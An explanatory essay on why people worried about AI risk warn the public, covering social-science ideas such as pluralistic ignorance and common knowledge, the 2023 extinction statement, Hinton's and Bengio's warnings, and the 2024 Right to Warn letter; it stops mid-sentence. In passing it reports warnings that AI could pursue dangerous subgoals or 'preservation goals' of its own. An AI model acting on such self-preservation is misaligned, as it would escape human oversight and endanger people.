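# Why people who worry about AI risk speak about it publicly, and how their speaking affects others

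## What public warning means, and why many people kept quiet before 2023

Some people who study or build artificial intelligence think it could one day cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and a number of them deliberately tell the public so. Philosophers call a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and severe damage to humanity's future, an existential risk. The worry is usually that people might fail to control superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whether the worry is sound is a question for computer scientists, among others, but psychologists and sociologists have more to offer on why worried people speak up and how their speaking affects everyone else.

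The speakers include academic researchers, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; insiders, meaning current and former employees of the frontier labs (the companies building the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind); and campaigners and popular writers. Their warnings take several forms. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023, and Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why people with such grave fears of a technology kept releasing it. Some insiders resign and explain why. Jacob Coxon did so when he left Anthropic in September 2026 and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Others write books, demonstrate outside company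 offices, or brief legislators and then publish which of them agreed. Confidential briefings and memos to one's manager do not count as public warnings here.

### Four reasons for speaking

People who warn about AI give several reasons for doing so, often together. An engineer who finds a crack in the dam above a town might have the same reasons for telling the townspeople. She may want them to judge for themselves whether to move or whom to vote for. She may think that people exposed to a serious risk have a right to hear about it from those who know, whether or not hearing about it changes the outcome. She may want them to press the council for repairs. Or she may suspect that two of her colleagues have also seen the crack, and that neither will mention it until somebody else does.

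Informing people and respecting their right to know are duties, so a warning the engineer gives for those reasons can succeed even if the council does nothing. It fails if it is false or exaggerated, or if she leaves out what a listener needs in order to weigh it, such as how sure she is and which other engineers disagree. If she wants to win support for a policy or make it easier for colleagues to speak, success depends on results. The relevant evidence is then polls, votes, laws and the number of colleagues who came forward, together with some estimate of what would have happened anyway. Critics and defenders of public warning can easily talk past each other because they may both be right when a critic shows that a warning changed no law and a defender replies that people deserved to hear it.

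These reasons can conflict. A speaker who wants support has reason to choose the framing that polls best, but if she also thinks she owes people her honest view, she has to give it even when it polls badly. The public's right to know places a stronger duty on insiders than on people who have only read the arguments, because insiders may hold facts that the people at risk cannot get anywhere else.

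### How a group can misread itself

People who speak up in the hope of making it easier for others to do so are assuming that many people keep a worry to themselves because they do not hear others voice it. Social scientists have terms for this pattern.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. For example, when nobody follows a lecture, each student may see no raised hands and conclude that the rest understand. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s and describes an early finding by his student Daniel Katz. Most of the white fraternity members Katz surveyed had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they wrongly believed that most other members did, and most of them consistently voted to keep minorities out.

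Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means publicly saying something other than what one privately thinks, for fear of how others will react. For example, an employee who dislikes her boss's plan applauds it in a meeting, and her colleagues then overestimate how much support it has. When this continues, it leads to what the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described as the spiral of silence. People who think their view is unpopular say less, which makes it look even less popular. If a street is split over a new bypass and the opponents see mostly posters in favor, they don't put up their own, and by the following week the street looks nearly unanimous.

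Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ten colleagues may each have noticed that the Friday meeting is useless, and may have said so to one another in pairs. If someone then says it aloud in the meeting, nobody learns anything new about the meeting, but each of them can now propose cancelling it without wondering how the proposal will look.

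Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been arguing since the 2000s that advanced AI was dangerous, started his 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work.) Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke was dense enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought each student was afraid of looking panicky, tried to look calm, and mistook the others' performance for real calm. He pointed out that smoke under a door is a better sign of fire than a ringing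 alarm, but people respond to the alarm because it creates common knowledge that leaving is not embarrassing. He did not expect AI ever to produce such an alarm, so he thought it was a mistake to wait for one.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts accepted about half of this. Grace (2021) replied that people often ignore fire alarms, and described a rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was ringing and people in groups still sat there. She argued that groups mostly escape danger more slowly, through accumulating evidence, escalating discussion and "brave people calling the problem early and eating the potential embarrassment".

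The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to speak. If only a decisive event can get people to speak, a worried person who speaks before it has little effect. But if embarrassment fades gradually, each early speaker makes it easier for the next, and one may lead many others to speak (sociologists formalize this as a threshold model, in which each person speaks once enough others have). Grace also noted that Latané and Darley themselves leaned toward a slightly different explanation of their results. The students may have failed to see the smoke as dangerous when the people around them seemed relaxed, rather than hiding alarm they felt. In that case an openly worried person helps by giving others information, whereas on Yudkowsky's account she helps by making it less embarrassing for them to show their alarm.

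Miller's review also covers groups that misjudged their own members' views because their most visible members were unrepresentative. In a 1972 study, students at Vassar College thought their peers were more liberal than they really were, because the most liberal students and faculty were also the most vocal. In the same way, a few prominent people who fear AI could lead their colleagues to overestimate how common the fear is. Whether a warning corrects or distorts a group's picture of itself depends on what the quiet members think, and it takes a survey to find that out.

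### A measured case: climate policy

The best-known survey of this kind is about climate. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults in April and May 2021 to estimate what percentage of Americans held certain views, then compared the guesses with Yale's national polling from the same year.

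| View | Actual share (%) | Average guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66 | 43.3 |
| Supports a carbon tax offset by cuts in other taxes | 67 | 36.6 |
| Supports wind and solar power on public land | 80 | 43.4 |
| Supports 100% renewable electricity by 2035 | 66 | 39.5 |
| Supports a Green New Deal | 66 | 37.9 |

Depending on the item, between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low. Supporters of these policies outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but the average American guessed nearly the reverse. Republicans were further off than Democrats, but the Democrats' average guesses were also below half. On the policies, people in every state were off by at least 20 points. Respondents with a doctorate were one point more accurate than those who had not finished high school.

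The comparison is careful because Yale had used the same survey company and the same descriptions of the policies, so a flattering description should have raised the guesses along with the support. The item on worry is less closely matched, since Yale had asked about "global warming". The study did not test the consequences of underestimating support. Sparkman and colleagues relied on earlier research that found people who believe they are outnumbered talk less and feel pressure to conform, and they could only infer that this had held back climate policy.

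Newer work is a reason to discount this result somewhat. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States by Kevin Tiede and colleagues. Tiede's team found that people underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones on any subject, because their estimates about big groups drift toward the middle. That can explain part of the American gap, but it does not easily explain why people estimated 66% support at 38%, since a drift toward the middle should stop at around half.

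The second finding is more discouraging for anyone who hopes that correcting the error will move people to act. When the researchers told participants that 68% of others were willing to give 1% of their household income to an environmental charity, participants became more willing to say they would give too, but their actual donations did not obviously change. Speaking publicly is perhaps more like saying one would give than like giving, so the result may be less discouraging for the spread of warnings than for the spread of sacrifices, but the researchers did not test this.

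People who misjudge others' views may underestimate either their concern or their enthusiasm. Law, Young and Syropoulos, in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, found a smaller gap in the expected direction. On average, Americans extended some moral concern 28 generations ahead and guessed that others stopped at 21. For AI, however, *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) presents a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments in which participants underestimated how positively others felt about the technology, so someone who speaks up about AI may find more enthusiasm than they expected.

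### Reticence before 2023

Some people who worried about AI warned about it publicly in the 2010s. In April 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark published an article on the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed a few months later, and in October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". *Diary of a doomer*, by a researcher who was new to the field at the time, describes the reception. Colleagues dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy and Russell as a leftover from the days before machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning, all played the danger down, and Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2016 the mockery had mostly turned into politeness. When the researcher told strangers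 at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would call that cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He writes that it felt like being in a cult whose beliefs others were too polite to discuss.

Researchers' fear of seeming like cranks came partly from the field's history. Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, gives "cultural and historical" reasons for his fellow researchers' dismissiveness. Several cycles of hype had failed to deliver, and by 2012 most of the field had stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed its ambitions to tasks such as driving. A contributor to the discussion of the 2022 essay *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* likened AGI to nuclear fusion, another subject with a long record of overpromising. A researcher who brought up the dangers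 of AGI therefore risked looking foolish both for taking AGI seriously and for worrying about it.

Another contributor to the same discussion, who had worked in the AI lab of a large technology company, said that raising AGI safety with colleagues, even over lunch, was a faux pas. It distracted people from the project at hand, implied that the project was harmful, and marked the speaker as a member of an unfashionable online crowd. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist whom the campaign group PauseAI quotes in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, put it more strongly, saying, "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". The former lab employee describes coolness and lost standing, but nobody losing a job. Still, a junior researcher depends on the good opinion of perhaps twenty people, so their coolness does serious harm.

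This evidence is all testimony, mostly given after the fact and mostly by people who were worried and eventually said so. It underrepresents researchers who kept quiet because they were not worried. Bengio, who became worried later, describes this in an interview that PauseAI also quotes. He thinks he did not want to think about the risk much because it is hard on one's ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous. That is neither preference falsification nor pluralistic ignorance, because a field full of people like the earlier Bengio would have been silent even if speaking out had carried no penalty.

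Many of the people who were worried thought they had to persuade the experts first. Researchers would have to do the safety work, and journalists and officials would ask them whether the danger was real, so a public alarm that researchers laughed at would do harm. This strategy's greatest success was the open letter of January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, released it on 11 January, after a conference it held in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories. The institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed coverage by the BBC, CNBC and *The Independent*. Four days after the release, Musk gave $10 million for research grants, according to the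 campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The letter eventually gathered more than 11,000 signatures.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, described the potential benefits of AI as huge, said it might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but did not use the word "extinction". This wording explains why such a wide range of people signed. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun did so at about the time that they were playing the danger down, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jen-Hsun Huang of Nvidia, Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed too. A joint letter can create common knowledge because all the signatories can see who else signed, but this one made it common knowledge that serious people favored research on making AI reliable.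 A scientist who privately feared a catastrophe could not learn from it how many of the others feared one too. By 2025 the same institute was collecting signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which makes it clearer what a signature means.

The letter helped make the subject respectable, if the diarist's change from mockery to politeness is any guide, but did not make it urgent. The former lab employee thought experts were slow to be persuaded because most engineers learn from the people around them which moral problems are theirs, so good arguments do little until the social signals change. If so, trying to persuade the experts first was the wrong order, and concern outside the field might have been what moved the people in it.

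Some people worried about AI risk also assumed that outsiders would be harder to convince than experts. In *The social alignment problem*, the writer found the case hard to explain to a fellow computer enthusiast, concluded that the average person was out of reach, and for a long time avoided the topic with non-technical friends. When the writer finally raised it, the friends agreed at once and finished some of the arguments themselves. This is an anecdote, and friends are an agreeable audience, but it is what one would expect if worried people had been guessing at public opinion without checking.

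The other argument for waiting was that people should warn the public only once they had something definite to ask for. This argument had some force, because a frightened public might support a measure that sounds protective but does nothing, or one political party might adopt the cause and the other reject it on reflex. Warnings about an immensely powerful technology might also draw people and money into building it, a danger known as an attention hazard. But it is easier to help people form an opinion than to change one, and if a movement waits until it has a finished list of policies, companies with popular products may shape public opinion first.

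As late as 22 December 2022, Grace still had to argue, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that not building the dangerous machines was an option "worthy of at least consideration". AI Impacts (2022) described the post on its blog as an answer to "18 or so reasons to reflexively dismiss slowing down AI". People who had not yet agreed that slowing down was thinkable were in no position to call for it publicly.

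A few had changed course by then. A researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, recalls in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* that he did much less technical work in 2022 and turned to outreach to both experts and the general public. He did this because he expected language models to become good enough during 2023 that Google would see them as a threat to its search engine, and because he had noticed at a rich person's party, before ChatGPT's release, that several well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI.

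## The one-sentence statement on extinction, May 2023

Many others soon joined the handful of people who had begun taking their worries to the general public in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and more than 100 million people were using it by January, according to Murray (2023). GPT-4 followed in March 2023. By the end of May, two nonprofits had tried to use the sudden interest in AI by collecting signatures. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2015 letter, asked for a specific measure in about 600 words, while the Center for AI Safety published a single 22-word sentence that asked for no particular measure.

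### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but was published a week later. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for AI-generated material, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Two of the letter's four rhetorical questions were about propaganda and lost jobs, and the other two were about "nonhuman minds" replacing people and humanity losing control of its civilization. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories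 first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

The letter covered so much that it was hard to tell what anyone meant by signing it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), who were students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory had not read it all. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter raised, and many worried more about misinformation, fraud or weapons.

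They signed to get attention, but from different people. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, was addressing regulators because he thought they, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave reliably in new situations, would have been content if the moratorium failed but people started paying attention to the risks. This was a course paper with a small and self-selected sample, so its proportions mean little. But even a few people like Vardi are enough to show that signing the letter was poor evidence of what a person believed.

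On 30 March, the day after the pause letter came out, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it with Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Asked whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted, she talked soberly about the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a "comprehensive process" already under way. Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky, who had said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. She and the room laughed. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the danger.

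Campaigners have since described this exchange as the White House laughing at extinction. That is a little unfair to Jean-Pierre, who, according to the transcript, laughed mostly at Doocy's delivery and said a moment later, "We are taking this very seriously". Still, within about a minute she had treated "profound risks to society" as a matter of policy and the death of everyone on Earth as a joke. Any scientist watching could see that it was safer to talk about risks to society than about extinction.

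### Hinton and Bengio explain themselves

Hinton had not signed the pause letter. On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google, where he had worked for a decade. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), a *Spectator* interview conducted ten minutes after the news broke, gives the fullest account of his reasons, which he called "complicated". He was 75 and found the technical work harder than he used to. He wanted to tell the public how responsibly Google had behaved, and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He also said that "there's inevitable self-censorship if you work for an organisation", even one that does not tell its staff what to say.

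The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he said he wanted to talk about AI safety without worrying about how it affected Google's business. He added, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." He was not accusing the company of silencing him. CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers* reports his tweet that he had left to speak freely, not to criticize Google.

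If one of the most eminent people in the field held back without being told to, younger researchers with mortgages probably held back more. Resigning also made him easier to believe, since he no longer had an employer's interests to protect, though at 75 he gave up less than a mid-career researcher would have.

He was alarmed by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. He also came to think that digital minds had a large advantage over biological ones, because what one copy learns, all the other copies can know at once. When asked how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, he first refused to give a number, then offered 50 per cent as a "very sloppy" rule for cases where one understands very little.

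Hinton did not expect his warning to change what the labs did. He told Lazarus he saw no chance "whatsoever" of a pause, because China would not join one. Brown reported for MIT Sloan that two days after the *Times* article, Hinton told a conference, "I'm sounding the alarm, saying we have to worry about this". Of the four reasons for speaking, his was to inform people. He had no policy to promote, and he described his candor as a relief from self-censorship but said little about its effect on colleagues.

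In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, posted in April 2023, Bengio explained that he had signed the pause letter "to alert the public", to put the issue on "more radar screens" and to start a society-wide debate. He wrote that the hope of slowing the companies was slim, but that people needed to start talking early because laws take a long time to pass. He also suspected that many people in the companies wanted regulation, because less cautious firms had been gaining an advantage since ChatGPT. At a press conference with Tegmark that BetaKit covered, the speakers described the pause as time for companies, governments and the public to understand AI and write suitable rules.

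In the same April post, he distanced himself from much of what others had written about existential risk and said the more likely danger was malicious or careless people using powerful tools. By the end of May, his name was listed second among the signatories of a statement about extinction.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, posted in August, Bengio describes how he came to worry. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI and accepted the argument intellectually, but he still felt good about his work. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and now he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Then he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make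 an AI agent controllable. His 20-month-old grandchild was also "very present" in his thoughts.

Bengio's August essay makes a good case for warning people about a danger while still unsure of it. He retells how the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed in 1939 about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction had perhaps a 10% chance of being possible, so he wanted to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Scientists should not claim more than the evidence supports, but people deciding what to do about a danger can't wait for proof. Bengio thought AI researchers were wrongly applying the scientific standard to a decision about danger. He was equally critical of people who expressed certainty about doom.

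Neither Bengio nor Hinton seems to have prompted the other. Bengio said in TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* that they had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other", and he went public first, in March. ChatGPT and similar systems had alarmed both men.

### One sentence and its two aims

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with work on other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers wrote that it could be "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and that they hoped to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion". They also wanted to "create common knowledge of the growing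 number of experts and public figures" who took those risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave Vincent another reason in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

The organizers used the game-theory term "common knowledge" correctly, and it explains why they chose a single sentence. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may wonder whether her head of department does too. She learns little from his signature on the pause letter, because he may have been thinking about propaganda or jobs, or may, like Vardi, have disliked nearly every line. But if he signed the Center's sentence, she knows he thinks that AI poses some risk of extinction and that the world should work to reduce it, because the sentence makes no other claim. He also knows that she can see his name there. Either of them can now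 bring up the subject without first having to establish that it isn't crazy to do so.

For this to work, the names have to be real. The pause letter's text leaked early, and pranksters added people who had never signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's staff confirmed signatories by email or through personal contact. An anonymous poll, without names and job titles, could have shown the researcher that many of her colleagues were worried, but not that Hinton and the head of Google DeepMind were willing to say so publicly.

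Publishing all the names together also matters. Suppose a field has 300 worried people who would each speak up if 20 others already had. On their own, none of them speaks, because nobody will be among the first 20. An organizer can solve this by approaching them privately and releasing all the names at once.

Newspapers had to summarize the pause letter, so different readers came away with different summaries. The Center's statement was only 22 words long, so DW and every other outlet could print it in full. When every reader has seen the same words, each can be fairly sure what the others have seen.

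The 2015 letter had attracted a wide range of signatories by leaving out extinction. The Center's statement focused on extinction and included little else. DW noted that the Center had not explained what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it.

The statement proposed no policy, which is presumably why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it. A pause would have stopped their companies from training the next model, but agreeing that reducing the risk should be a "global priority" committed them to nothing that anyone could later check. The statement also gave no probability, so someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% and someone who thought it was 50% could both sign. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* later cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the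 chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%.

The sentence also did not specify how AI might cause extinction. DW summarized Bengio's list of routes, which the Center had published shortly beforehand: a person might order an AI to do harm, a designer might describe its goal badly, the AI might adopt dangerous subgoals of its own, or competition between AIs might favor selfish ones. Signatories who feared terrorists would not necessarily support the same laws as those who feared a superintelligence taking over. So on 30 May it became common knowledge that many eminent people thought the risk of extinction from AI was real enough to work on, but readers could not infer much more than that.

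### What followed, and how much the statement caused

Hundreds of people signed. Besides Hinton, Bengio and the three chief executives (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), they included Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, professors at Chinese universities and the two computer scientists who wrote the standard AI textbook. Climate scientists, a former president of Estonia and the singer Grimes also signed. The press release noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. LeCun, who worked there and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was notably absent.

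A week later, the Center for AI Safety described the aftermath in its newsletter. It reported that the *New York Times*, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC had covered the statement. It also reported that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had shared the statement on Twitter with the comment "The government is looking very carefully at this", and had mentioned urging AI companies to put guardrails in place. The Center then contrasted Jean-Pierre's laughter with a new American research plan that explicitly called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence".

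The American example does not show much, because governments take months to write research plans, so a statement published at the end of May can hardly have shaped one that was out by early June. The British example is better, since Sunak was replying to the statement itself. But his reply was close to Jean-Pierre's in March, when she was asked about the pause letter and said the government was dealing with the matter. This time, a head of government gave that sober answer to a text containing the word "extinction". That is some evidence that the Overton window, the range of views people can voice in politics without seeming extreme, had widened, though it comes from only one politician, and not the person who answered in March.

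Much of the political attention came before the statement. Vincent notes that Altman and Hassabis had already met Biden and Vice-President Kamala Harris that month, that Altman had told Congress the technology could "go quite wrong", and that the G7 leaders had agreed in Hiroshima on the need to discuss rules for AI. The poll that the Center cited, in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, also predated the statement. In April, before Hinton resigned, Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office until February, credited "the chatbot moment" with making AI a subject for people other than experts.

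ChatGPT is therefore the best explanation of why people were talking about AI at all. The statement and Hinton's resignation more plausibly affected what they talked about. Without them, journalists would still have written about cheating students, lost jobs and strange chatbots, but might have left extinction to Yudkowsky. Democracy Now! opened a program that week on the possibility that AI could lead to human extinction. Its guests were Bengio, Tegmark and Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against racism and sexism in AI. On 22 June, The Hub reports, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether AI research posed an existential threat, so the warning had at least opened up discussion with its opponents.

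It is harder to say whether the statement made it easier for ordinary researchers to voice concern. A survey could have asked AI researchers, before and after 30 May, what share of their colleagues they thought were worried, much as Sparkman and colleagues did with Americans and climate policy. Bengio's testimony is weaker evidence, but it is consistent with such a change. About a year after the statement, he wrote that people were discussing extreme risks more and no longer "systematically" ridiculing them, but were still not taking them seriously enough. The subject was still uncomfortable in October 2023, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' interview with him, *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), covered "taboos among AI researchers".

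### The objections

The researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, responded within about a week in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023). He wrote that he respected Bengio and Hinton but could not see how AI could cause extinction. He acknowledged risks such as bias, inaccurate answers, lost jobs and concentrated power, and weighed them against better healthcare, safer cars and cheaper goods. He also relayed other people's objections, including that talk of doom distracts regulators from present harms, and Christopher Manning's view that a quiet majority of AI researchers did not share the fear.

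One of those objections came from the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that every new technology sets off a moral panic. Ng thought he had a point. People once feared that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies, and about ten years before the statement, Musk, Bill Gates and Hawking had warned about AI and no catastrophe followed. But in Andreessen's examples, as Ng presents them, the people who built the elevators were not the ones panicking, whereas two of the leading figures in deep learning signed the Center's statement. Both had played down the danger during the earlier wave. Ng himself described the new wave as more intense and as having the support of prominent scientists. Hendrycks preferred the precedent of the nuclear scientists who discussed the consequences of the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. Some past alarms were false and others were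 true, so these precedents do not show whether this one is justified.

Ng had difficulty seeing how AI could cause extinction, partly because the statement gave him names he trusted but no reasoning. He said he felt an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and that he would talk to people who took the risk seriously and report back. The statement did not persuade Ng, a prominent skeptic, but it led him to ask others for their reasons, which is one of the clearest effects anyone can trace to it. He would have been less likely to do so if the signatories had been strangers.

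The organizers answered the charge of alarmism. Hendrycks pointed out that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and said it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Bengio had faced the same charge over the pause letter in April, and replied that no expert could be certain that powerful AI would never be used in catastrophic ways. This is a fair reply to someone who is sure there is no danger, but it is weaker against someone like Ng, who wanted a concrete account of how the harm would happen. Readers had to turn to Bengio's longer essays for that.

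The Center replied to critics worried about present harms partly by supporting some of their policies. In its newsletter, it backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit known for its work on such harms, to make developers legally liable for damage and to let humans override automated decisions. Bengio reports that people asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because the topic would "suck all the air out of the room". He refused, writing that nobody asks campaigners to stop talking about climate change to keep attention on child labor, and that he would have understood the request only if those making it had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible.

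The Center for AI Safety later wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter 65* that the 2023 statement was meant to establish a consensus about the risks, whereas the pause letter had called for a specific policy. This is a reasonable defense of the statement's vagueness, but only a partial one. People can easily praise such a general claim and then do nothing about it, and the statement gave voters no way to check whether a government or a company had kept its word.

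### After 2023

Politicians were still discussing the subject later in 2023, when Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit that by Bengio's count brought 30 countries together. Bengio went on to chair an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Meanwhile, the companies kept building. "No one paused", according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage that OODA Loop's *A godfather of AI remains concerned as ever about human extinction* reproduced in 2025. They had instead spent hundreds of billions of dollars on more advanced models. The executives who signed the statement had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, but it did not oblige them to stop, and they raced one another to build systems that might cause extinction.

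Hinton and Bengio kept warning about AI. Hinton used his Nobel Prize speech to call for "urgent and forceful attention" to AI safety. In October 2025, Bengio was still telling reporters that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could cause human extinction (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). That autumn both men signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for it. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* lists Steve Bannon, Richard Branson and Prince Harry among the other signatories. Signing was a considerable shift for Hinton, who in 2023 had seen no chance of even a six-month pause.

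The new text was short, like the 2023 statement, but it added a demand. This seems to have changed who signed, since the Center's newsletter highlighted Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right but named no head of a frontier lab. Critics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball complained that the text lacked detail about how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. The same defense would have applied to the 2023 statement, although most of the details were still missing two years later.

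People who warn the public may also need to correct their warnings if the outlook changes. In January 2026, Bengio said his new research on safer AI had made him more optimistic about humanity's future "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*).

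## The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and the public's right to know

Hinton could speak freely after he left Google, but people leaving OpenAI found it harder because the company pressed them to sign a lifelong agreement. On 17 May 2024, Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the terms from a *Vox* report. The agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Vox* thought this stake was likely worth millions of dollars.

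Former employees who had agreed not to criticize OpenAI had also agreed not to disclose that agreement, so an outsider who noticed that few former employees criticized the company might have concluded that few had complaints.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. This put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That month, the company had already disbanded its team on the long-term risks of AI. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, had resigned and written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

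OpenAI backed down within a week of the *Vox* report. It told former employees in a memo that it had not canceled anyone's vested equity and would not, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release people who had already signed, unless the agreement was mutual. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that documents leaked to *Vox* suggested otherwise, since he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat.

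### The letter and its four requests

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed. Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who was still at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The other six signed as "Anonymous", and four of them were still at OpenAI. A worried researcher at OpenAI could learn from the letter that at least four of her colleagues shared her concerns, but could not learn their names.

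The signatories believed AI could bring great benefits. The risks they listed ran from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. They thought companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and they asked them to commit to four things:

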